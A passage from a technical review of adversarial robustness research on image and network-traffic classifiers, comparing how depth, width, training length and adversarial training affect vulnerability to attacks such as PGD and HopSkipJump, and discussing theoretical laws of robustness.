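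This comparison does not isolate depth, because the deeper networks also had about four times as many features. It also did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence. This matters because elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLUs to gradient masking by inactive units. An adaptive attacker could replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or search without gradients. A network with a single layer of 64 hidden units is small enough for software to determine its robustness by computing the worst perturbation exactly.

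The tanh and ELU networks provide better evidence about depth itself because their derivatives do not drop to exactly zero for negative inputs. Attacks on these networks also succeeded more often as depth increased, so masking by ReLUs cannot explain the whole trend.

It is less clear whether the trend matters in practice. As elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge, real attackers rarely have access to a detector's gradients. They also have to keep the altered traffic working, and many traffic features depend on one another.

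### Image classifiers that became harder to attack

Older experiments on image classifiers often found that depth helped. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, altered random pixels in MNIST digits instead of following a gradient. They inverted pixels anywhere in the image, turned white pixels black, turned black pixels white, or altered pixels along the digit's edges. They changed up to 200 pixels per image, about a quarter of the original 784.

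Cheng and Hu trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers until each reached 99% accuracy on validation images. The deeper networks generally kept more of that accuracy as noise increased. For every type of noise except edge changes, the main improvement came between 34 and 50 layers, which is again where the block design changes.

Random pixel changes measure something closer to average sensitivity than to adversarial instability. After 200 random pixel changes, ResNet-50's accuracy was between 30% and 51%, depending on the type of noise. DeepFool, a gradient attack that typically altered at least 200 pixels, reduced a similar network's accuracy to 13%.

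Depth also did not predict which designs would do best. After 200 white-to-black changes, VGG-19, a 19-layer network without residual connections, was 75% accurate, compared with 45% for ResNet-50. A network with one hidden layer also did better than ResNet-50 on edge changes, with 61% accuracy against 40%.

In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers with attacks that query a network without access to its gradients. The classifiers were ResNets, VGG networks and DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attacks generally needed more noise to fool the deeper networks within a family. On one photograph of an airship, the HopSkipJump attack added 8.4% noise to fool ResNet-18, 16.3% for ResNet-50 and 28.6% for ResNet-152. These percentages measure the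 loss of visual similarity between the original and altered images.

However, HopSkipJump starts with a large change and gradually reduces it, and Juraev and colleagues allowed only 20 rounds. The attack may have left more noise on deeper networks because it ran out of rounds before finding a smaller perturbation. The pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Juraev and colleagues suggest that the networks' low accuracy on that dataset may be the reason.

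Their comparison of different designs again shows that depth is a limited predictor. The HopSkipJump attack needed an average noise of 0.081 for the 22-layer GoogLeNet but only 0.015 for the 65-layer ShuffleNet V2. The results varied widely between images, with standard deviations larger than both averages.

The strongest of the older evidence comes from *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers with full access to their gradients, searching for the smallest perturbation that made each network choose a randomly selected wrong class. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks required slightly larger perturbations, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The attacks succeeded almost every time, so failed searches are a less likely explanation for the differences.

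Across network families, the more accurate networks tended to be easier to attack. AlexNet, with 8 layers and 57% accuracy, was the most robust of the 18 networks. Su and colleagues fitted a trend to only the six networks with the best robustness for their accuracy. It predicts that halving the error rate reduces the perturbation required for an attack by roughly 60% of AlexNet's value. A small MobileNet was about as accurate as AlexNet but easier to attack on every measure, so low accuracy does not ensure robustness.

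The two findings are compatible because network families differ in much more than depth. Su and colleagues found that networks in the same family had similar robustness despite differing in depth and size. With a large perturbation limit, adversarial images made for one ResNet, DenseNet or VGG network almost always fooled networks of the same design but a different depth. Adding layers without changing the design seems to leave most of a network's weaknesses in place.

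### Why the results differ

The table lists the main differences between the experiments. "Shared images" means that the test used only images that every network classified correctly.

| Experiment | Attack | Control for clean accuracy | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, plain networks | Five gradient steps | Shared images | More sensitive up to 32 layers, then mixed |
| Kent, ResNets | Five gradient steps | Shared images | Almost none |
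| elShehaby and Matrawy, traffic, 2025 | FGSM | Nearly equal accuracy | Less robust |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, digits, 2025 | FGSM | Accuracy within about 3 points | Depends on ε |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, traffic, 2026 | FGSM, PGD and BIM | Nearly equal accuracy | Less robust on average |
| Cheng and Hu, ResNets | Random pixel changes | Training to 99% accuracy | More robust |
| Juraev and colleagues | Queries without gradients | Shared images | More robust, except on CIFAR-100 |
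| Su and colleagues | Repeated gradient steps | Shared images in a second test | Slightly more robust within three families |

elShehaby and Matrawy explain their contrast between traffic and digits by the number of inputs. With 784 pixels to alter, an attacker can fool even a shallow digit classifier. With only 78 traffic features, a shallow classifier starts out more robust and has more to lose from extra layers.

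Later work supports the claim that more inputs help the attacker. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used sets of images that differed only in resolution. When the resolution increased from 64 to 400, the average squared change per pixel needed to cause an error fell by a factor of about 15 on one dataset and 6 on another. However, this result does not show how adding layers affects vulnerability. A large number of inputs does not always make depth unimportant. Kent's plain networks classified photographs, which have far more inputs than MNIST digits, and still became much more sensitive between 2 and 8 layers.

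Residual connections better explain the contrast within Kent's results, since the ratio rose several-fold in plain networks and hardly at all in ResNets. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also found that residual connections improved robustness, in networks that compute their layers by repeated optimisation. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes residual networks as more robust, but its experiments concern networks trained on attacks.

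Cheng and Hu concluded the opposite because VGG-19 was more robust to their random noise than ResNet-50. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since residual connections could limit how much sensitivity grows with depth without making a ResNet more robust than every plain network. Kent's two-layer plain networks, for example, had lower ratios than any of the ResNets.

Attack strength also matters, but it does not explain every disagreement. Two of the studies that favoured depth used random changes or limited queries, which can miss small adversarial perturbations. Su and colleagues used strong gradient attacks and still found a slight benefit from depth within families, while elShehaby and Matrawy used PGD and found that depth hurt. These results come from very different data and architectures.

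Matching networks on clean accuracy can also leave important differences between them. Two networks may both classify an image correctly but by different margins, so the same change in output may change only one network's prediction. Training every network to 99% accuracy, as Cheng and Hu did, can require a different number of passes through the training data at each depth, and the length of training may affect sensitivity. The digit classifiers in the 2025 study by elShehaby and Matrawy reached only 87% to 91% accuracy without an attack, whereas Cheng and Hu's network with one hidden layer reached 97%. The 2025 classifiers may have been far from fully trained, so their results are a weak guide to image classifiers in general.

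### Recent tests of image classifiers

An experiment that isolates the effect of depth would keep the block design, width and training data fixed, train each depth several times and test the networks with strong attacks. Recent studies of image classifiers each fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports robust accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for networks with standard training. At the same perturbation limit, VGG-16 reached 41%, ResNet-50 46% and DenseNet-161 57%. Robust accuracy rose with depth, but the networks also differ in how their layers connect, so the increase may not be due to depth alone. A wider ResNet-50 with the same number of layers reached 51%, a gain about as large as that from VGG-16 to ResNet-50.

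*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that average attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. That average covers random noise, masks and image corruptions. The number of weights depends on width as well as depth.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, came closer to isolating depth. They used 20-step PGD to attack ResNets of 50, 101 and 152 layers, which share a block design, but reported those results only for versions trained on attacked images. Of the three standard versions, they tested only ResNet-152, and only with attacks made for other networks.

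## How the length of training affects sensitivity

If training stops at a target accuracy, a deeper network that reaches it in fewer steps has also had less training than a shallower one. If the deeper network is then easier to attack, the cause could be its extra layers or its shorter training. The clearest example of this problem is an experiment that varied width rather than depth, to test a theorem about how many weights a robust classifier needs.

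### Why robust classifiers need many weights

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measure robustness by class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this distance does not depend on the scale of the output scores.

The theorem concerns $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a family of classifiers with $p$ adjustable weights. It assumes that even the best classifier in the family makes some errors on new data, for instance because some labels are wrong. Suppose training pushes the error on the training examples below that unavoidable level by an amount $q$. Then, with high probability and apart from constants, class stability $S$ is at most about

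$$S \lesssim \frac{1}{q}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{n\,d}}$$

where $c$ is larger for data that are more spread out. A network with about as many weights as training examples can fit noisy data only if its decision boundary runs very close to typical inputs. Removing that restriction takes on the order of $nd$ weights. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 47 million.

This is an upper limit, so a large network can still be fragile. Depth affects the limit only through the number of weights. At a width of 2,048, going from four hidden layers to eight increases the number of weights from about 14 million to 31 million, which raises the limit by a factor of about 1.5. Widening the network to the same number of weights would raise the limit by the same factor.

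### Networks that stopped after two passes

von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. With four hidden layers, class stability rose steadily with width, as they expected. With eight, it first fell as the networks got wider.

The narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the training data to reach 99%, or roughly 1,600 steps with batches of 256 images. The widest needed only two passes, or roughly 470 steps. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width across the whole range. It also rose with width among very wide networks, up to 16,384 units, which all needed about the same number of passes.

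Stopping training at a target can therefore make a network that learns quickly look fragile. Training every network for the same number of passes doesn't isolate the effect of width either, because the widest networks had five more passes after reaching 99%, while the narrowest had almost none. Part of the restored trend may come from that additional training.

The distances are also estimates, because von Berg and colleagues searched for the smallest successful perturbation with several attacks and recorded a distance of 2 when none succeeded. When the attacks miss a nearby error, the network looks more stable than it is, but capping the distance at 2 makes the most robust networks look less stable than they are. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images overall and failed mainly on the largest networks.

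### Why margins keep growing

von Berg and colleagues attribute the effect of extra passes to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes and a margin $m$, the loss on a correctly classified example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Its slope has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The slope never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps widening the margin after the prediction is correct.

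A wider margin may only reflect larger output scores, which don't move the decision boundary. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, removed this effect by dividing the smallest margin in the training set by the size of the weights:

$$\bar{\gamma} = \frac{m_{\min}}{\|\theta\|^N}$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the weights and $N$ is the number of layers. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by $2^N$, so this normalised margin stays the same. Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The normalised margin gives a lower bound on the distance from a training example to the decision boundary, so training for longer can improve robustness.

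The normalised margin can grow very slowly. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST at a fixed learning rate, it was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes. Lyu and Li also measured larger distances to the decision boundary on both training and test images.

This theory supports the explanation for the MNIST result but does not prove it. The networks in that experiment used batch normalisation, which the theory does not directly cover, and some had not yet fitted every training image. Seven passes is also far fewer than 10,000.

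### When stopping early is best

An analysis of very wide networks reached the opposite recommendation. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied regression, in which a network predicts a number instead of a class. The training targets are the values of a true function $f^*$ plus random noise. The network is so wide that its weights barely move during training. An attacker may shift an input $x$ by a distance of up to $r$, and the adversarial risk is the average worst squared error:

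$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \left(\hat f(x') - f^*(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Hou and colleagues proved that if training stops at a suitable time, this risk falls at the best possible rate as data accumulate. If training continues until the network reproduces every noisy target, the risk instead grows at least in proportion to $\log(nr^d)$.

The quantity $nr^d$ is roughly proportional to the number of training points within the attacker's reach. At each of these points the network's output equals the true value plus that point's noise, and the attacker can pick the point with the largest noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest value is typically at most about $3\sigma$ among 100 points and $4.3\sigma$ among 10,000. The risk therefore grows slowly but without limit as the number of points increases.

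In experiments on two artificial datasets and one set of medical records, adversarial risk fell and then rose with training time. After the minimum, it climbed sharply on the one-dimensional dataset but levelled off on the other two. A network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, developed narrow spikes at the noisy examples.

In this theory, the best stopping time grows as $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$, where $s$ describes how smooth the true function is. The exponent is the same for any fixed number of layers, but depth could still change the constants, which the theorem does not specify.

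### How both results can hold

Label noise is probably the most important difference. MNIST labels are mostly correct, so widening the margins strengthens predictions that were already right. In the regression problem, every target contains noise, and fitting the targets exactly makes the learned function deviate from the true one.

Squared error and class stability also measure harm differently. If the correct class leads by 5 and a spike reduces that lead to 2, the squared error is 9, but the prediction doesn't change. A spike lowers class stability only if it brings the decision boundary closer. Class stability also doesn't depend on whether a prediction is right, so a network can have high class stability and still be confidently wrong.

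The MNIST networks trained for a few passes around the point where they fitted the data, while the theorem of Hou and colleagues for one-dimensional inputs guarantees harm only at times beyond $n^7$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 100 examples, that is $10^{14}$ units of time. Their experiments show that damage can begin much sooner, but the theorem does not establish when training starts to do harm.

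The two theorems are also compatible. The limit derived by von Berg and colleagues implies that a network that fits noise needs many weights to be robust. Hou and colleagues show that even an extremely wide network can become fragile when it fits noise, so size alone is not sufficient.

### The effect of the starting weights

Training can raise or lower sensitivity, depending on the size of the initial weights. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) passed a curve between two MNIST digits through a network and measured its length after each layer. In random networks with large weights, the length grew exponentially with depth, as expected in the chaotic phase. Training shortened the curve when the initial weights were large (a variance of 16 divided by the layer width) and lengthened it when they were smaller (3 divided by the layer width).

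Raghu and colleagues conclude that training trades off fitting the data against keeping the output stable. A deep network with large starting weights is more sensitive at first, so stopping its training early could leave more of that sensitivity in place. Raghu and colleagues didn't test this directly, and Kent's trained networks had higher susceptibility ratios than the untrained ones.

### Robustness that appears late

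Some networks become robust long after they have learned to classify new images. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using standard training and measured its accuracy under PGD attack throughout. This robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched clean accuracy after 200,000.

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. Humayun and colleagues found that the borders between regions first gathered around the data and later moved towards the decision boundary. This left the function simpler around each image.

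Deeper networks reached this stage sooner, both when depth increased from 2 to 6 layers in a digit classifier and when it increased from 6 to 12 in a small language model. After the same number of training steps, a deeper network could therefore look more robust because it is further along. Random labels delayed the change, and batch normalisation prevented or greatly delayed it. Von Berg and colleagues used batch normalisation in their networks, so delayed robustness probably doesn't explain their result.

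Gradient masking is a concern because very long training can make the loss so small that PGD gets almost no gradient. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one without gradients. Robustness still rose late in training in several designs, including a digit classifier at a perturbation limit of 0.03. It rose earlier in larger language models, which they suggest is due to the much larger training set.

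### Robust overfitting

Longer training often makes a network less robust when the training images contain attacks. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks at the best point in training and at the end.

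| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at pass 100. Smoother schedules gave a smoother decline and a lower peak. Rice and colleagues also varied the width of a residual network. Robust accuracy fell late in training at every width, but the widest networks had the highest peaks. More training and greater width therefore had opposite effects on robust accuracy, even though both let a network fit its data more closely.

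Clean accuracy may not reveal the decline in robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that lost their robustness between the best and final checkpoints. The final network still classified the unperturbed images correctly, but small perturbations changed its predictions. The decline also depends on the size of the attacks used in training, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it much milder when perturbations were limited to 2/255 than at larger limits.

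*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to memorised hard examples. The argument starts with a linear classifier, in which an example at distance $z$ on the correct side of the boundary changes the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^z)$. This factor is 0.27 for a hard example at distance 1 and 0.02 for an easy one at distance 4. An attack that moves both examples 1 unit closer to the boundary raises the factors to 0.50 and 0.05, so training concentrates even more on the hard example.

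In the CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise just as robust accuracy on test images began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 barely changed. Removing hard images after 100 passes improved robust accuracy on test images, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone that fitting these images causes the decline. This is consistent with the regression result, where the damage also comes from fitting examples that don't represent the general pattern.

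A fast start doesn't seem to cause or prevent the decline. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compared training algorithms on the same 18-layer network. After 10 to 15 passes, the network trained with Muon withstood all the tested types of attack on about 40% to 44% of images. The figure with ordinary gradient descent was 25% to 35%. Several Muon runs still overfitted later.

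The decline isn't inevitable either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a modified form of adversarial training whose final network was about as robust as its best one. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data exactly and remain robust on new data if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation.

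### How to compare depths fairly

Most depth experiments control training length in only one way. Kent used a fixed number of passes, for example, while Cheng and Hu trained to an accuracy target. A fair test would compare depths at equal steps, equal training loss and equal compute, and report all three results.

| Held equal | What it controls | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Number of weight updates | How far each network trains after fitting the data |
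| Training loss | How closely each network fits the data | Number of updates, and the scale of the output scores |
| Compute | Total arithmetic | Both the number of updates and the final loss |

Suppose a 20-layer network needs twice as much compute per step as a 10-layer one. In the first comparison, both should train for the same number of steps, say 10,000. In the second, each should stop when it reaches the same loss. In the third, the 10-layer network should train for 10,000 steps and the 20-layer network for 5,000, so that both use the same compute. The second comparison should match loss rather than accuracy, because two networks can both classify 99% of the training images correctly with very different margins.

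Saved checkpoints from one long run can serve all three comparisons if the learning rate is constant. If the rate falls during training, each comparison needs its own run with a complete schedule, because robust accuracy can jump or start to fall after the rate is cut. The learning rate also has to be tuned separately for each depth. With adversarial training, researchers should report both the final network and the best one, chosen using separate validation images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images and came within 0.2 percentage points of the best robust accuracy on the test set.

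Researchers should measure robust accuracy and the distance to the decision boundary at every stopping point, using the same strong attacks and several random starts. If the deeper network is more fragile in all three comparisons, training length is an unlikely explanation. If it is more fragile only at equal compute, it may simply have had too few updates. If it is more fragile only at equal loss, the cause may be that it stopped training sooner, which could be tested by training it for longer.

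## Depth in networks trained on attacks

Under standard training, added layers had mixed effects on robustness. Adversarial training attacks the training images at every step, which gives the network more to fit, so extra layers can help. They also require more computation, because the attacks run through every layer.

### A minimum over a maximum

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

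$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change to $x$ that raises the loss most. The minimum is the trainer's problem, given that attacker. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so most methods approximate it with PGD. One update then has three steps:

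1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take $k$ PGD steps that raise the loss on each image.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and update the weights by gradient descent, as in standard training.

The next batch needs new attacks, because the weights have changed.

Suppose that one input value averages 0.5 for class A and −0.5 for class B, while a thousand others average only 0.02 and −0.02. Standard training uses all of them, since a thousand weak clues add up. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.031 can shift the average of each weak clue for class A from 0.02 to −0.011, so that it points to class B. Training on attacked images therefore shrinks the weights on the weak clues. The strong clue only falls from 0.5 to 0.469 and stays useful.

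### What the attacks cost

Each PGD step runs the network forward to compute the loss and backward to get the gradient with respect to the image. The weight update takes one more forward and backward pass. An update with $k$ attack steps therefore takes $k+1$ pairs of passes, so training with ten steps takes about 11 times as much computation as standard training.

A more detailed count gives a somewhat lower figure. In most layers, the forward pass, the gradient for the layer's input and the gradient for its weights each take about the same amount of arithmetic. An attack step doesn't need the gradient for the weights, so it takes two units of arithmetic, while a training step takes three. Ten attack steps and an update then take 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as a standard update. Some methods also train on the clean image, which raises the factor to 8.7. *Adversarial Robustness Limits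 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses such a method and puts the factor at 9.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) reports training times for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with two graphics processors. Standard training took 1.2 hours, training with one attack step took 2.9 hours, and training with seven steps took 9.1 hours. On larger photographs, training with one step took 2.2 times as long as standard training, and training with seven steps took 7.1 times as long.

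The multiplier also applies to added layers. If doubling the depth doubles the compute per pass, each ten-step update of the deeper network takes about 22 times as much compute as a standard update of the shallower one. The break-even rule for depth stays the same because the attacks multiply compute by the same factor at both depths, but a wrong choice of depth wastes far more compute.

### Cheaper attacks and how they fail

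"Free" adversarial training updates the weights and the perturbation together, using gradients from a single backward pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. "Fast" adversarial training takes one FGSM step from a random starting point.

Goodwin and colleagues extended the fast method to perturbations limited by straight-line distance and tested it with 20-step PGD. Networks trained with one attack step were more accurate than those trained with seven against small perturbations, but less accurate against large ones. One-step training can also fail completely through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses.

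Networks trained with PGD can still fail against longer attacks if training uses too few attack steps. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 on an equal mix of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs, using five attack steps. Its accuracy was 41.5% under 10-step PGD and 0.0% under 2,000-step PGD. Training with 30 steps raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack to 20.9%, and leaving out the clean photographs raised it to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille attribute much of the harm from mixing to batch normalisation, which then uses one set of statistics for two very different kinds of image.

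### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille then trained deeper ResNets on attacked photographs alone. The attacks used 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing, with a limit of 16/255. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error, so these accuracies aren't comparable with results for untargeted attacks. The last column of the table shows robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

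| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 0.69 |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 0.68 |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 0.69 |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 0.69 |

Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised the robust accuracy of networks trained on attacks by 2.4 percentage points. With standard training, the same increase raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, and accuracy leveled off beyond 200 layers. Xie and Yuille conclude that even a 152-layer network is too shallow to fit attacked images well.

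Going from 152 to 638 layers adds 4.5 points, a small gain for roughly four times the compute. Halving the batch size of the 152-layer network added 1.1 points without such an increase in compute, and changing how batch normalisation works in the last ten passes added 3.0.

Most of the gain in robust accuracy also came from better classification in general. The deeper networks recognised more photographs, and about the same share of those withstood the attack. If that share had stayed exactly at its 152-layer value, the rise in clean accuracy alone would have taken the 638-layer network to 45.7% robust accuracy, which accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained.

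### Correct predictions and stable predictions

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) made this distinction measurable. A network is robust on an image if its prediction is correct and no allowed perturbation changes it. Clean accuracy is the share of images that meet the first condition, and perturbation stability is the share that meet the second, whether or not the prediction is correct. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier, so robust accuracy depends on both measures.

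The balance between them depends on a weight $\lambda$ in the training objective:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \left[ L(\theta, x', y) - L(\theta, x, y) \right]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ gives stability more weight. TRADES, a widely used variant, replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how far the attack moves the network's predicted probabilities. The TRADES paper used $\lambda = 6$.

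Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at a limit of 8/255. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

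At a fixed $\lambda$, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. Between width factors 1 and 5, the gain in accuracy far outweighed the loss of stability. Between 5 and 10, the two roughly cancelled. Tripling $\lambda$ increased stability, reduced clean accuracy by some amount, and made the widest network the most robust. The best values of $\lambda$ were 9, 12 and 18 for width factors 1, 5 and 10, so researchers who tune $\lambda$ on a small network and reuse it on a large one will underestimate the large network's robustness.

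The theory behind this result also involves depth. Wu and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks whose weights barely change in training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most proportional to $\sqrt{mN}$, where $m$ is the width and $N$ the depth. Doubling either one raises this limit by 41%, but the actual gradient may be smaller, and the experiments varied only width. In the ImageNet results, the share of correctly classified photographs that withstood the attack did not fall with depth.

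### Why robustness may need more weights

The usual explanation for why large networks help here is that they have more capacity. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each point, which may take a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone, as a standard classifier does.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave this idea a precise form. Suppose a model with $p$ adjustable weights fits $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, and its squared error on them is lower than the noise level $\sigma^2$ by an amount $q$. Then, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant $K$ is at least on the order of

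$$\frac{q}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting the data takes about $n$ weights, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about $nd$. Von Berg and colleagues derived a limit on class stability that involves the same trade-off.

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry, which means that the outputs of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average. A function has to be steep to return 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. If the labels are random, the chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant $K$ fits all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. The chance that any of $M$ such functions fits is at most $M$ times that bound. A model with $p$ weights of moderate size can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. A good fit is therefore unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/K^2$, and solving for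 $K$ gives the law.

The law assumes that no weight is enormous. Under this assumption, depth matters only through its effect on the number of weights. Bubeck and Sellke proved that without the assumption, the law can fail once a network has three layers.

Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with data, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The relevant $d$ is probably an effective dimension, smaller than the number of pixels, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. For MNIST, an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives $nd$ between about a million and ten million. This is roughly the range in which networks became robust on MNIST in an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, between 200,000 and 3 million weights. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion weights, while the networks then being trained for robustness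 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

That second estimate is sensitive to the dimension used. Bubeck and Sellke cite a measurement that puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40. With 14 million images, this gives 560 million weights, which existing networks had already reached. CIFAR-10 is a harder test for the capacity argument. Even if every pixel value counts, $nd$ for its 50,000 training images is about 154 million. A network with 68 million weights is then within a factor of 1.5 of the smoothness limit, yet networks of that size still fail on about half of attacked test images. The law gives a minimum size for a smooth fit, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one or that it will be robust on new images.

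### Later versions of the law

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition. For arbitrary bounded data, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes proportional to $n^{1/d}$. For MNIST, with 60,000 examples and 784 input dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.01, so the number of examples has almost no effect on the bound.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the original law with explicit constants, so one can check when it applies. The theorem requires $nq^2$ to be at least $4096 \log(16/\delta)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $q$ is the noise level of the labels and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, $q$ has to be at least 0.63. Labels between −1 and 1 can't have a noise level above 1, and the noise in MNIST is far lower than 0.63. A more realistic $q$ of 0.05 would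 require about 9.5 million examples. The trade-off may hold for smaller datasets, but this proof doesn't establish it for them.

The law concerns the fit to training data, whereas robust accuracy concerns new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of it. For example, suppose the noise variance is 0.04 and a smooth function has a mean squared training error of 0.01. If an attack can change the function's output by at most 0.05, its worst-case training error is at most $(0.1 + 0.05)^2$, or 0.0225. On new data, no function can have an error below 0.04. A smooth function that fits noise therefore looks more robust on training data than it is on new data, here by at least 0.0175.

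More and colleagues derived lower limits on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. For all smooth functions together, the limit again grew as $n^{1/d}$. For only those functions with a small loss, it also depended on the size of the attack. Neither limit depends directly on the number of weights, so neither can give a reason to prefer a deep network or a shallow one.

Older upper bounds on how much attacks add to the difficulty of generalising grow with a network's depth and width. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derived a bound that depends on neither, and in experiments on real data the added difficulty did not rise sharply as networks got deeper. The growth in the older bounds may therefore come from the method of proof, as with the product bound on the Lipschitz constant.

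### Where the layers go

Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that two networks with the same number of weights can differ in robustness by about 6 percentage points. They started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each, written 5-5-5. They varied the number of blocks in each stage among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and trained all 125 combinations on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255 and ten attack steps.

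The best network, 9-7-1, had a robust accuracy of about 54% under 20-step PGD. It had 22 million weights, about half as many as the 5-5-5 baseline, which ranked 45th with about 52%. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million.

The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Huang and colleagues checked this pattern by changing one stage at a time while keeping the others at five blocks. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

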